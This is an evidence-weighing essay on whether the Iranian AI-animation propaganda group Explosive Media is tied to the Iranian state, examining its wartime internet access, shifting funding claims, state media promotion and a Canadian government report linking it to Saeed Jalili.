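Whatever route the group used to get online, by April the authorities had almost certainly noticed it and chosen to leave it alone. Even if a helper abroad did all the uploading, the police could still have arrested the members in Tehran.

Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the tolerance was deliberate. She told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, that a younger generation had been given "the green light" to publish this kind of content. In her account, the Revolutionary Guard began investing in media companies aimed at young, worldly audiences about ten years ago, but the old guard resisted until the war killed many of its leaders. If so, the war explains why this humour appeared only in 2026. But a general change of policy doesn't show that anyone approved this group's videos.

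### What the group posted when access returned

On 26 May, as internet access began to return, Explosive Media greeted its compatriots on Telegram, where it had more than 17,000 subscribers. According to The National, it wrote: "While you were defending our country in the streets ..."

The message is the closest the group has come to acknowledging that it had something other Iranians lacked. It distinguishes between "you", who were offline, and "we", who were not, but doesn't explain the difference, perhaps because the group thought no explanation was needed. Many Iranians wanted one, as the white SIMs had drawn criticism that Tehran had shut down the internet for most people in order to shape the story of the war. If the group had spent three months evading the censors at its own risk and expense, it might have been expected to say so, if only to head off suspicion. But admitting to an illegal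 connection where the police could see it would have been foolish, so the group's silence is only weak evidence of cooperation.

The same message also marks the end of the period the access argument can cover. Restoration was patchy. NetBlocks warned that the service was still heavily filtered, and Cloudflare, an internet company that tracks traffic, saw the increases mostly in Tehran. But a group in Tehran with an ordinary SIM card and a cheap VPN could now plausibly post a video, so being online was no longer evidence of a permit. The threats against Laura Loomer in July therefore can't be used to judge whether the people behind them had one.

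### The kind of tie it supports

For the 88 days that it does cover, the argument gives good support to toleration, and somewhat weaker support to a permit. A permit is a little more than toleration, since the state hands over something valuable and doesn't merely look away. The Wall Street Journal's word, "blessing", is about right for this, and better than "cooperating", which makes it sound as though the two sides had divided up the work. (The paper also thinks the group had some financial help, which is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.)

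Permission to go online does not show that anyone ordered a video, paid for one or chose its target. Mohajerani's offer was open to people who already spread the government's message, so a group of enthusiasts could have qualified by doing what they were doing anyway. Even if Alimardani is right that the state was trading access for amplification, it could have been rewarding work that nobody commissioned.

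A permit would still matter for the group's claim of editorial independence, because the state can take it back. According to Filterwatch (2026), on 13 March, less than a week after the first Lego video, the secretary of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace restricted the white SIMs of Oil Ministry staff who needed them for oil transactions, and many other holders reportedly lost theirs too. If Explosive Media had a white SIM, it would have known that better-connected people than its members had just lost theirs, and it would have had a reason to avoid certain jokes even if nobody told it to.

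A permit would also not show which state institution favoured the group. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) describes state institutions still fighting over who decides on internet access as the blackout ended. Alimardani refers to "the regime" without saying which office would have issued a SIM card.

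## Money: donations, sales and the Iranian government as a customer

Payment from the state would be a closer tie than a permit to go online, which the state can grant at almost no expense. Explosive Media has changed its account of its finances more than anything else it has told reporters. On 9 April, McNeil quoted the group as saying "We don't even receive any funding". That weekend, the BBC published an interview in which one of the makers called the Iranian government a "customer".

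### What the group has said about its income

On 15 April, according to The National (2026), the group appealed to the public on Telegram for "additional funding" to improve its animations and cover their costs, and posted a QR code for Bitcoin and Solana accounts. On 17 April Al Jazeera reported the group's explanation that it makes its content first and sells it to state-affiliated outlets afterwards. In November "Mr Explosive" told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that the group makes money by selling and licensing its music. Gooya News reports that he also claimed a member of the US armed forces gives the group part of a monthly salary.

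| Date (2026) | What the group said | How the public knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | It receives no funding, and friends work unpaid on their own laptops | Direct quotation in McNeil |
| 11–12 April | The Iranian government is a "customer" | One quoted word from the BBC interview, repeated by other newsrooms |
| 15 April | It needs "additional funding" and takes cryptocurrency | The group's Telegram post, quoted by The National |
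| 17 April | State-affiliated outlets buy finished work | Al Jazeera's report |
| 30 November | It sells and licenses music, and a US service member donates | Paraphrase of the CGTN interview by Gooya News |

YouTube closed the group's channel under a policy that also covers financial scams, but the cryptocurrency appeal was probably not the reason. The channel was gone by 12 April, three days before the appeal, though the group may have asked for money earlier as well.

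### One word from one interview

Every report of the "customer" remark comes from the same BBC interview, but the reports have little in common beyond that word. The Jerusalem Post, which gives the most detail on how the remark came up, reports that Mr Explosive at first denied working for the Iranian government and called it a customer only under questioning. According to the paper, the BBC said he had never publicly confirmed this before.

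Reporters supplied most of the interpretation of the word "customer". Prager (2026), in *Iran Blasts YouTube Ban on Lego Mockery Videos*, wrote that the remark implied "possible collaboration", which is Prager's inference. EnterpriseAM's *How Iran’s viral Lego-themed AI videos are adding a new dimension* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the government "could be" one of the group's clients. The Independent's report, in a copy on Newswav, makes a much stronger one, that he "admitted the Iranian regime commissions him for videos". Those are the reporter's words, and the report neither quotes him to support them nor uses the word "customer".

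The part of the remark that favours the group is no better documented. RTÉ wrote that the spokesperson had called Explosive Media "editorially independent", but did not put the phrase in quotation marks. Newsrooms do quote him as saying "totally independent", which The Jerusalem Post attributes to his previous interviews. He may well have claimed editorial independence when he spoke to the BBC, or RTÉ may have chosen the word "editorially" to reconcile the group's claim of independence with its having a state customer.

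"Customer" is probably a translation, since EnterpriseAM describes the makers appearing in interviews as shadowy figures speaking Persian. A South Korean paper, The Asia Business Daily, puts the remark in the first person and uses "client" in its headline, *"Iran Is My Client"... Man Behind Anti-American 'Lego' Videos Speaks Out*. In English, a client is more likely than a customer to have ordered something, but that word choice is too weak to support an argument. Gooya News, writing in Persian, reports that he called the Islamic Republic one of his *moshtariyan*, though it may have translated this back from English. The word covers both people who buy ready-made goods and people who commission them. Persian has a separate word for an order, *sefaresh*, and no report says that he used it.

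He also said that it was "honourable to work for the homeland". The Jerusalem Post presents this as a defence of his relationship with Tehran, and it may have been. But a volunteer could say the same, because in Persian, as in English, working for one's country does not have to mean being paid by it.

### Which statements can be true together

The statements made from 12 April on are compatible. A group can sell clips to state television, take donations from admirers abroad and earn money from its songs in the same month. The word "additional" in the Telegram appeal also fits, because it suggests that some money was already coming in. The November account contains no retraction of the earlier ones. Gooya News doesn't say who licenses the music, and a state channel that paid to use a song would be both a licensee and a government customer.

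The group's denial on 9 April is hard to reconcile with selling work to the government. Someone who sells finished work could honestly deny having "funding" if the word means only grants or a budget. But the group told McNeil that its members were working voluntarily and doing everything themselves, and it didn't mention sales. It also denied more than funding. "No connection to the government" is McNeil's paraphrase, but the group's own X account confirms it. In a reply to an Associated Press journalist, quoted by Prager, the account complained of "the same false claim" that "we are connected to the government".

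The group had probably already sold something when it wrote to McNeil, and either left that out or didn't think a sale counted as a connection. It could still have been telling the truth on 9 April if the first sale came afterwards, but that leaves very little time. The BBC interview was out by 12 April, and the BBC must have recorded it somewhat earlier. McNeil doesn't say when the group wrote to him, so the gap might be a week or two, but a first sale in that gap would be quite a coincidence.

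The group may have made the Revayat-e Fath animation that state television showed near the start of the war. If so, it supplied state television, whether or not it was paid, weeks before it denied any connection. The animation is the only possible sale that has been identified.

The likely cost of generating the videos makes the 15 April appeal easier to believe than the 9 April claim that a few friends were covering everything. Commercial video models have typically cost about 10 to 50 US cents per second of footage. If the group discarded ten clips for every one it kept, a two-minute video would need about 1,320 seconds of footage and cost between $130 and $660. Three videos a week would cost roughly $400 to $2,000, which is a lot of money for students in Tehran. This is a rough estimate, and the group could have paid far less with a flat-rate subscription or with free models on its own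 computers.

The appeal for Bitcoin donations is weak evidence against heavy state funding, since a well-funded group would have less need to ask. But asking also makes a group look independent, whether or not it needs the money. RRM Canada seems to have this in mind when it writes that Explosive Media "presents itself" as an outlet in need of donations.

The group's claim about a donation from an American service member suits its propaganda so well that it needs more support than the group's word. A cryptocurrency payment doesn't include the sender's name or employer, so the donor would have had to tell the group who they were, and the group would have had to believe it. Even if the claim is true, part of one salary wouldn't be enough to pay eight or nine people, and the donation wouldn't show whether the Iranian state also pays the group.

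### Purchase or commission

In the version Al Jazeera reported, the group decides on a video, makes it and then finds a buyer, whereas in The Independent's version the state asks the group for a video. Both rest on thin evidence. The Independent's reporter may have heard something in the podcast that justified "commissions", or may have chosen the word because customers usually commission film-makers. The group was explaining itself after several days of coverage of the "customer" remark, and had good reason to describe the more innocent arrangement.

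The group's speed counts somewhat in its favour. It was finishing its ceasefire video within minutes of Trump's announcement, and it is hard to imagine an official ordering the video, agreeing a price and approving the script that quickly. But speed does not rule out a commission that leaves the choice of subjects to the group. A channel could, for example, pay a monthly sum for ten clips about the war.

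It is odd that anyone would buy these videos, because the group posts them online for free and McNeil reports that state media reposted some of them. An outlet that pays may be getting something extra, such as a clean copy for broadcast or the right to show the video first. Or the payment may be a way of supporting the group. In that case the group could still be making the content first and selling it afterwards, as it says, but the buyer would be more a sponsor than a customer.

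Repeated sales also make it harder to distinguish independent work from commissioned work. After several sales to a broadcaster, a group knows which clips the broadcaster wants and may well make the next one with that in mind, even though nobody has ordered it.

In most reports of the BBC interview, the customer is "the Iranian government", but in Al Jazeera's it is state-affiliated outlets. The two are different in Iran, where the supreme leader, not the elected government, appoints the head of state television. It would help to know which buyer is meant, because a state-owned broadcaster buying short films from outside producers is fairly ordinary business, while a payment from a ministry or the IRGC would be harder to explain as ordinary trade.

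### The Wall Street Journal's claim of financial help

The Wall Street Journal went further than calling the government a customer. In an article carried by To Vima, it said that Explosive Media seems to have the rulers' blessing and "a degree of financial help" from the state. The paper has good sources, so this deserves some weight. But the reasons it gives are that Iran restricts its media, that only selected people had internet access, and that embassies, state-run entities and an IRGC-affiliated news site spread the group's work. These reasons support the claim that the rulers approve of the group, but none of them concerns money.

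The article mentions an embassy post of 13 April, so it came out after the BBC interview, and "financial help" may be a rewording of the "customer" remark. If so, the rewording changes the meaning, because paying for a video is help only when the price is more than the video is worth to the buyer, or when nobody else would buy it. The paper may have had another source, but it didn't mention one, so readers can't assess it.

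The same article cites Narges Bajoghli on the Revolutionary Guard's investments in media companies, but she doesn't name Explosive Media as one of them. Such an investment in the group would matter more than any sale, because investors usually get a say in how a company is run. EnterpriseAM follows its account of the group with her remark to New York Magazine about a "new generation of IRGC content creators". As quoted, the remark refers to a generation of creators and not specifically to Explosive Media, though readers could easily take it that way.

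### The missing records

Nobody appears to have published a contract, invoice, bank record or other evidence of a payment from the Iranian state to Explosive Media. RRM Canada argues for a state link but offers no evidence of payment. Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) calls the group a company with employees, but it cites no registration and relies on the "customer" remark for the tie to the government. If the group is a registered company, Iran's official gazette should name its directors.

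There also seems to be no published analysis of the group's cryptocurrency wallets, which is surprising because Bitcoin and Solana keep public ledgers. Anyone who scanned the QR code in April could look up the accounts and see the date and amount of every payment in and out. A few hundred small transfers after 15 April would suggest real donors, while one large transfer from a wallet that investigators had already tied to an Iranian institution would suggest funding from that institution.

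Finding no state money in the group's donation wallets would be only weak evidence against state funding, because a state broadcaster in Tehran can pay a supplier there by bank transfer in rials. Nearly empty wallets might be more informative, since they would mean that the group had kept going for months on other income. Some of that income could have come from music. RRM Canada lists accounts on Spotify and SoundCloud, but streaming services usually pay well under a cent per play, and because of sanctions the group would probably need someone abroad to collect the money.

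### What a customer can control

A sale shows that someone in the state apparatus knew how to reach the group and pay it, which makes the April denial of any connection very hard to defend. Whether it gave the buyer any influence depends on how much of the group's income came from the state, and the group has never given a figure. If state outlets paid for one clip in ten, the group could risk annoying them, but if they paid for nearly everything, it would have reason to please them without being given orders, as a newspaper does when the government buys most of its advertising.

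Even if the group depends heavily on the Iranian government's money, its videos might not show it, because both want to mock Trump and praise Iran's armed forces. A video that the group released although the government disliked it, or dropped after the government complained, would be better evidence of whether the group is independent. None of the newsrooms that interviewed the group has reported either.

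## Promotion by state media and officials

State outlets promoted Explosive Media's Lego-style videos almost from the start. The earliest known case involved a video in which Trump wakes in a cold sweat while Iran attacks American warships. Graphika, a company that analyses how material spreads online, traced it to a post on the group's Telegram channel. Within an hour of that post, Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the IRGC, and the Russian state broadcaster RT had reposted the video. RT's copy drew about 850,000 views on X.

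*Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026), a feature for IranWire, describes Tasnim and RT as routinely sharing the group's videos on X within an hour, while other coverage of the trace describes a single early video. One quick repost could be luck, but repeated quick reposts by the same two outlets would suggest that someone was sending them the files. Graphika's public log of the war, *Iran War Monitoring the Online Threat Landscape* (2026), doesn't settle the question because it doesn't include the trace. The omission isn't suspicious, since Graphika calls the log a sample and offers its full reports to clients.

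RRM Canada found something similar, possibly for the same video. It saw Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts, including RT and Iran Radio PS, promoting the group's first Lego-style video on X within 12 hours of its release on 7 March. However, the Iran Radio PS post linked in the endnote for this claim is on Instagram, not X.

An hour is fast for a video from a channel that hardly anyone outside Iran had heard of. The simplest explanation is that someone at Tasnim already followed the channel. The group had been posting in Persian since June 2025, and with most Iranians offline, an editor in Tehran had fewer channels to watch. A member of the group may also have sent the video to a contact at the agency, which wouldn't be surprising if RRM Canada is right about one presenter's political past.

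RT's repost came within the same hour as Tasnim's, and nobody concludes from it that Explosive Media works for Moscow. That is a reason not to infer much about the group's ties to Tehran from Tasnim's repost. According to The New York Times' *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*, Graphika documented many cases of Russian and Chinese state media amplifying Iran's narratives, and of Iran amplifying theirs. RT may simply have been following Tasnim's posts.

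### How much of the audience came through Iran and Russia

RRM Canada also tried to measure the effect of this promotion. Of the 83 million views it counted in March, it attributes about 4 million, or 4.38 per cent, to accounts located in Iran or Russia. It concludes that state-controlled media helped the first video reach a mainstream audience but did little for later videos. The report contains two small numerical inconsistencies that don't affect this conclusion much. It gives 83 million elsewhere as a number of users, and 4.38 per cent of 83 million is about 3.6 million, not 4 million.

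The conclusion is plausible, because by April many people were promoting the videos without being paid. Tabriz writes that the lead singer of The Strokes, an American rock band, told the crowd at the Coachella festival that he had wanted to show them one of the Lego videos from his laptop.

But an account's location doesn't reliably show whether a state runs it. If staff at Iran's embassies in South Africa and Thailand post from Pretoria and Bangkok, for example, the embassies' accounts would count as coming from neither Iran nor Russia. RRM Canada's breakdown by platform also covers only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. If the 83 million figure covers only those platforms too, it leaves out X, where the embassies do much of their posting and where RT's copy drew its 850,000 views.

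It is also unclear whether RRM Canada recorded the location of the viewers or of the accounts that posted the videos. If it recorded the viewers' location, the 4.38 per cent shows only that few people in Iran and Russia watched, as expected when Iran was almost entirely offline, and not who promoted the videos. If it recorded the posting accounts' location, the Iranian share should include Explosive Media's own accounts, unless a VPN made them appear to be elsewhere. Including them would make state media's share even smaller than 4.38 per cent. RRM Canada's conclusion depends on this second reading, and its wording (views "emanating from accounts") suggests it. State media therefore probably did little to promote the videos on TikTok, where the videos had their largest audience, but the figure doesn't show whether the same was true on X.

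Even a perfect count of how the videos reached people would not identify who made them. The Iranian state could commission a video that ordinary users then spread, leaving state accounts with almost no share of the views. State television could also supply the whole audience for a video that a student made unprompted. RRM Canada can report a small role for state media and still call the group state-linked without contradicting itself, because it bases the link on evidence about people, not on view counts.

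The larger audience figures that circulate cover much more than Explosive Media. Cyabra, an Israeli company that looks for coordinated activity on social media, counted 145 million views, which some coverage attributes to Lego-style videos. According to Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, that figure covers more than 37,000 pieces of pro-Iran content of all kinds, from 28 February to 7 March. Explosive Media released its first Lego-style video on 7 March, so its Lego videos can account for very few of those views. RRM Canada cites an estimate of over a billion views in the first month of the war, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that tracks pro-Iran activity online. That estimate covers Iran's AI-driven operations as a whole, including videos with Minecraft and Pixar-style characters.

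### What the embassies share

Iranian embassies also shared Explosive Media's videos. Anyone can buy a blue badge on X and pose as an embassy, so EBU Spotlight checked the accounts it analysed against a list on the foreign ministry's website and confirmed they were genuine. Before the war, such accounts mostly posted about trade delegations and agricultural programmes, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that engagement with them has since risen thirtyfold. In April, the embassy in Tajikistan posted an anti-Trump video that drew 23.4 million views in just over two days, though EBU Spotlight does not credit that video to Explosive Media. The embassies could therefore give a small group a large audience.

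Iranian embassies shared videos from a wide range of creators. In April the embassy in Tajikistan posted a video with the logo of TheForbiddenClothes, an account that sells merchandise and has claimed that the moon landing was fake. The embassy in South Africa posted a parody by Snicklink, a German who makes AI comedy, in which Trump sings about a blockade. Snicklink replied with a new clip in which Trump complains, "You people are not supposed to publish my video." IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* reproduces a post in which the same embassy called a video by PersiaBoi, another maker of pro-Iran clips, a "masterpiece".

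Iranian state outlets also promote groups that the state probably runs. Graphika links the hacking group Handala to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. In March, according to Graphika's log, the state broadcasters Press TV and HispanTV promoted Handala's claim that it had hacked the personal devices of the FBI's director. Iranian state accounts have also promoted a German comedian, so their promotion of Explosive Media doesn't show whether that group more closely resembles Handala or the comedian.

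### The foreign ministry's defence

The most prominent official support came after YouTube closed the group's channel. On Monday 13 April Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, complained in a social media post, which Prager quotes at length, that YouTube had shut down "an independent animated YouTube channel" that he said had grown organically. This goes further than an embassy's repost, because a senior official was defending a specific small group against a foreign company. But it doesn't show whether the group was linked to the state, because a government would defend a useful supporter and its own front in much the same words, and would call either one independent.

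Two days earlier, the maker known as Mr Explosive had told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer, and EBU Spotlight pointed out that Baghaei left this out of his post. According to EBU Spotlight's account of the interview, Mr Explosive also said that he could use "journalist internet" granted by the government, and the Iranian regime had commissioned the team for several projects.

By the maker's own account, the group was online with the state's permission. This largely settles a question that Alimardani could answer only by inference from the blackout.

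The reported commissions suggest a closer tie than the sale of finished clips, though the evidence for them is weaker. EBU Spotlight does not quote Mr Explosive's words about commissions, and The Independent uses similar wording to describe the same interview. Still, two newsrooms are less likely than one to have chosen the verb carelessly. If they are right, the group's later claim that it sells finished work describes its usual practice at most.

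Iranian media have continued to praise the group. Tabriz writes that outlets close to the government credit its videos with breaking the "global media empire's" control over the narrative. He adds, without naming a source, that the videos were reportedly made by the Islamic Republic's "soft war officers". Ali Khamenei used that phrase for years to mean university students and other young supporters who would defend the system in the media, so it fits the group's description of itself at least as well as it fits an IRGC office.

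The latest example, from 2 December, is Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026), which credits the group with "international recognition" for its videos about the war. A research centre in Jordan publishes the list annually, so the honour did not come from Iran. Press TV had the same reason to report it as any national broadcaster has when a compatriot wins a prize abroad.

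### The Revayat-e Fath watermark

The Jerusalem Post reported that a Lego-style clip about the strike on the Minab school, which Tasnim shared on 10 March, had an "apparent watermark" of the state-run Revayat-e Fath institute. A watermark can be better evidence of authorship than a repost, because the maker usually adds it. If Explosive Media made the clip, it was working under a state body's name in the second week of the war. The article is about YouTube's ban on Explosive Media, but it cites the clip as an example of Iran's earlier use of such imagery, not as the group's work.

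Revayat-e Fath is an established film producer. According to Iran International, its name, which means "the narrative of conquest", comes from a series of documentaries about the Iran-Iraq war by Morteza Avini, a pro-government film-maker. In 2011 it produced the feature film *Golden Collars*, which repeated the authorities' version of the mass protests of 2009. The Algemeiner's *Cultural Center Backed by Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Plans to Produce Films*, from 2024, describes it as backed by the IRGC and reports that it was planning films about Iran's attack on Israel that April. It could presumably make a two-minute animation or commission one.

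The group's representative, however, claimed that the name was the title of two of its videos. Tabriz credits Explosive Media with a video called "Narrative of Conquest", about the opening of the war and Iran's retaliation. This supports the representative's claim, unless Tabriz mistook a studio's name for a video's title.

Tabriz may not be reliable on this point. The article dates the group's response to a YouTube removal to 27 February, the day before the war began. The right date may be 27 March, when YouTube first suspended the channel. Tabriz also describes the group as the continuation of another called L.O.S.E.R., apparently mistaking the hook of one of the group's raps for the name of an earlier group.

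More of the evidence suggests that the institute made the watermarked clip. The clip is apparently the wordless video that state television showed, and a report by the French news agency AFP on SpaceWar also credits that video to the institute. Most of the group's Lego videos have English rap. We Got This Covered's *Iran just used Lego to go after Donald Trump, and it's jaw-dropping* says that state media released a Lego-style video similar to the state television one in 2025, with Trump, Netanyahu and Satan. The clip that Adnkronos described on 10 March has the same three characters. In 2025 Explosive Media was still filming presenters talking in Persian, so someone else probably made the earlier video, and whoever did most likely made the later one too.

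The 2025 video may also explain why NDTV dated the group's Lego videos to that year. It means Iranian state media used Lego figures before the group did. Explosive Media may have taken the idea from them, which would not have required any order or contact.

News reports have confused the two producers in both directions. IBTimes UK credits Revayat-e Fath with a series of Lego animations, including one in which American soldiers walk into rivers of blood, and does not mention Explosive Media. Revayat-e Fath may have made several, or the article may have credited it with Explosive Media's work. Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* (2026) begins with a clip from Iran's state media but calls the video "banned" in its headline, although the channel that YouTube banned was Explosive Media's.

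Comparing the watermark in a good copy of the clip with the logo on the foundation's older films would probably resolve this. A match would show that the clip was the foundation's, or at least that the foundation had put its name to it. If the mark is just the two words in ordinary lettering, it could be a title. For now, the watermark is fair evidence that a state body made one Lego-style clip, and very weak evidence about Explosive Media.

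### YouTube's reason for the ban

YouTube and the group give different reasons for the channel's closure. A YouTube spokesperson told AFP that the company had terminated it for violating its policies on "spam, deceptive practices, and scams", The Jerusalem Post reported. The group said YouTube had objected to "violent content", and asked its followers whether Lego-style animations were really violent. Both accounts may be accurate, since YouTube could have suspended the channel in March for violence and terminated it in April for another reason. But the spokesperson's quoted statement doesn't explain the March suspension.

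It's also unclear what action other platforms took. The Jerusalem Post, citing AFP, mentions American reports that Instagram had also removed the group. Prager, writing the same week, found that its content appeared unaffected on Instagram, X and TikTok. RRM Canada says only that platforms frequently took down individual videos for breaking their terms of service.

YouTube did not give as its reason a finding that the Iranian government ran the channel, though platforms do sometimes publish such findings. PolitiFact notes that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed an Iran-linked influence operation. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told RFE/RL about a Meta report on Iranian operatives who posed as Americans and set up fake news organisations. Explosive Media, by contrast, told its audience that it was Iranian and on Iran's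 side, so if it deceived people about its identity, it did so by concealing how close it was to the state.

A platform is better placed than most outsiders to detect that kind of concealment, because it can see log-in records and which accounts share a device. Google, which owns YouTube, has for years published a regular bulletin on the channels it closes as part of state-linked influence operations. An entry for Explosive Media would be much stronger evidence of a state link than a spam violation, but none of the news reports on the ban mentions such an entry.

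## The Canadian government's finding of a link to Saeed Jalili

The hosts of Explosive Media's Persian videos show their faces, so outsiders can try to identify them without the platforms' log-in records. Analysts at RRM Canada traced one host to the 2024 presidential campaign of Saeed Jalili, a hardline politician with a seat on Iran's top security body, and concluded that the group is "likely linked" to Jalili. The finding is useful because it doesn't depend on the blackout, the sales or the reposts by state media, but its main weakness is that nearly all the evidence for it concerns one man.

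### The unit and its report

Canada's foreign ministry has run the unit since 2018. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada*, the unit's analysts watch more than 25 online platforms for foreign operations that harm Canadian interests, and publish some of what they find. The unit also houses the secretariat of a G7 mechanism for the same work. Most of the specific operations it has made public were Chinese.

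Canada has had no diplomatic relations with Iran since 2012, so it is not a neutral party. But RRM Canada says it reached its finding through open-source analysis, so readers can in principle check the evidence. The analysts may know more than they can publish, though they don't claim to.

RRM Canada's report has no exact publication date. The government's library catalogue gives only the year 2026, and the date field on the web version is blank. The text discusses what Canadians saw "between March to June 2026", and a copy was online by 22 July, so it probably came out in June or July. The release was quiet, and on 24 August the report was still missing from Global Affairs Canada's *News*, the unit's list of announcements, where the latest entry was from April.

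Before the report came out, the group had called the Iranian government a "customer". RRM Canada leaves this out and writes only that the group "denies any links to the state". The omission is strange because the remark would have helped RRM Canada's case more than anything in the report. RRM Canada had time to add it, since the report cites an article from 17 April, five days after the remark became public.

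### Jalili's position

Jalili, who is 61, lost part of his right leg in the Iran-Iraq war. From 2007 to 2013 he was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and led Iran's nuclear negotiations. Western diplomats found him almost impossible to bargain with. He has run for president three times. In 2024 he won about 13.5 million votes, or 45 per cent, in the run-off and lost to Masoud Pezeshkian.

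Jalili still sits on the council, which coordinates Iran's security and foreign policy, according to Al-Monitor's *Mohsen Rezaei appointed as secretary of Iran's top security body* (2026). RRM Canada describes him as the supreme leader's representative there, but he is one of two. The other, since August, is Mohsen Rezaei, a former IRGC commander, according to Press TV's *Leader appoints veteran IRGC commander Mohsen Rezaei as his representative* (2026). Rezaei is also the council's secretary and second-in-command, the job Jalili left in 2013. The president, who beat Jalili in the election, chairs the council. Jalili has a say in security policy, but he doesn't run a ministry or a branch of the armed forces.

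### From a host to a campaign

RRM Canada began with the group's Telegram channel, where several hosts present videos in Persian. One of them, whom it calls "Individual 1", appears in more than twenty videos. The earliest one RRM Canada cites is message number 3 on the channel, from the day the channel opened. In a screenshot, he tells viewers that the Strait of Hormuz is still closed and mocks a 48-hour ultimatum to open it, so he was apparently still presenting during the 2026 war.

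This is the most reliable part of the evidence because anyone can check it by watching the videos and counting. Someone who has been in a team of fewer than ten since its first day probably has some say in it, although presenters often read what other people write. The unit says only that he is "likely involved in content production", and it has no evidence that he founded the group, runs it or works on the raps.

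The analysts then turned from Telegram to Instagram, where a post of 17 March 2026 with a Lego-style video lists as a collaborator a man who RRM Canada says "strongly resembles" Individual 1. RRM Canada doesn't explain how the analysts compared the faces, and people often misjudge the faces of strangers. But the identification is probably right, because an unrelated lookalike would be unlikely to share credit for one of the group's videos.

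The text of RRM Canada's report spells the man's surname one way, but a screenshot in the web version shows an account name that differs by one letter. The account name is more likely to be correct, since he presumably chose it himself. The slip doesn't undermine the identification, but a government that names a private person based on a resemblance ought to spell the name correctly, because a reader who searches for the wrong spelling may find the wrong man.

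On Instagram, a "collaborator" shares credit for a post, which then appears on the profile of everyone listed. RRM Canada points out that the man must have approved being listed. But it places the post on Explosive Media's account, while its own endnote credits a third account, which is listed first among the three collaborators in the screenshot. The caption begins "Iran has just dropped another Lego video" and mentions a traditional end-of-year celebration, presumably the fire festival of Chaharshanbe Suri, which fell that evening. People don't usually announce their own work like that. Most likely the owner of the third account wrote the post, and the man and the group both agreed to share it. That would show that they knew each other and promoted videos together, but not that he made this one.

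Someone approved the post from his account in the third week of the blackout. Unless he was abroad or another person was using the account, he too had a connection that nearly all Iranians lacked. People around a politician as senior as Jalili may well have had white SIMs, which would be a fairly ordinary explanation for how the group got online. This is a guess, and RRM Canada doesn't suggest it.

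For the campaign itself, RRM Canada cites an Instagram post from 12 June 2024 and an X post from 28 June, the day of the first round, and concludes that the man belonged to Jalili's social media team. It also reproduces an image of Individual 1 on what it calls Jalili's Instagram account in 2024, with a Persian caption that translates as "A lot of money, and it's gone." The image connects the host to the campaign by his face, so the connection doesn't depend on his name. However, he could have appeared in Jalili's clips without belonging to the team, and RRM Canada doesn't say whether anyone paid him.

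That Instagram account is called "aqaye.president", roughly "Mr President", and a Telegram account has almost the same name. RRM Canada treats both as Jalili's own without explaining how it knows. The name is an odd choice for the official account of a man who has never been president, though it would suit a campaign page or a page run by admirers. RRM Canada also seems a little unsure, since it writes that Jalili or his associates "likely" consented to the use of the Telegram account to promote Explosive Media. It would not need to guess at their consent if his staff ran the account.

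### The referral with the wrong dates

The evidence so far shows only where one presenter used to work. The last piece would be more important because it would show Jalili's side helping the group. RRM Canada writes that in June 2025 the man appeared on the Telegram account and told its users to follow him at Explosive Media. The group opened its channels on 25 June, so the referral would have come within six days, when hardly anyone had heard of it. If so, people around Jalili knew about the group almost from its first day.

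The posts that the unit cites for this are from the wrong months:

| Date | Event, according to RRM Canada |
|---|---|
| 12 and 28 June 2024 | Posts it cites for the man's work on Jalili's campaign |
| 22 December 2024 | Instagram post it cites for the referral |
| 15 January 2025 | Telegram post it cites for the referral |
| 25 June 2025 | Explosive Media opens on Telegram and Instagram |
| June 2025 | Its date for the referral |
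| 17 March 2026 | Instagram post lists the man as a collaborator |

The channel didn't open until June 2025, so nobody could have sent followers to it in January 2025. The French version of RRM Canada's report has the same June date and the same two posts, so this isn't a typing error in the English. The report includes a screenshot of GB News but no image of the referral.

The most mundane explanation is that someone pasted in the wrong links. The two posts may show only that the man was still appearing on Jalili's accounts that winter, and the real referral may have gone uncited. Alternatively, the group may already have been active under a different name or account. That would strengthen the finding, because the project would then date back to within months of Jalili's defeat. Or someone may have added the link to the old posts later, since Instagram captions and Telegram channel posts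 are both editable. The referral would then be real, but the posts alone wouldn't show when it was made.

It is also unclear who referred people to Explosive Media. In the English text the man himself directs them there, while the French reads as though the account invited its subscribers to follow him there. The difference matters because a presenter may promote his new project on an old employer's page for his own benefit, whereas an invitation written by the people who managed the account would be an endorsement.

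The report contains other minor errors, which suggest that nobody checked the text closely and make it more plausible that the link is wrong. RRM Canada describes the twelve-day war as still under way when the group launched on 25 June 2025, although the ceasefire had begun the day before. The English version also has two spellings of the Telegram account's name.

The analysts probably did see a referral of some kind, because the detail is specific and they had no obvious reason to make it up. But as published, the claim has no supporting source. The endnotes give the web addresses of both posts, so a Persian speaker could check their contents in a few minutes if they are still online.

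### "Directly linked" and "likely linked"

RRM Canada isn't consistent about how sure it is. In the first sentence of its summary, it says it has "directly linked" the videos to the Iranian state. Two paragraphs later, it says the group is "likely linked" to Jalili. In discussing the evidence, it refers to a "possible connection" and to material that ties "an individual collaborator" to the state.

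These can't all be right. In the report, the only link to the state is through Jalili, so it can't be more certain than the link to him. The link to Jalili depends on four claims: that the host is the man from Instagram, that this man worked for the campaign, that the accounts were Jalili's, and that the referral happened. If each were 90 per cent certain and independent of the others, there would be about a 66 per cent chance that all four were true. This estimate is a bit low because the claims support one another. A genuine referral, for example, would leave little doubt about who the host is. Even so, it is fair to call the link to the state "likely" but not to use the word "directly".

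The word "directly" doesn't fit even if it was meant to describe the kind of link rather than the unit's confidence in it. The path goes from a group to one of its presenters, then to a politician's campaign, and then to a council on which the politician has a seat. The French version also says "un lien direct", so the wording isn't peculiar to the English version.

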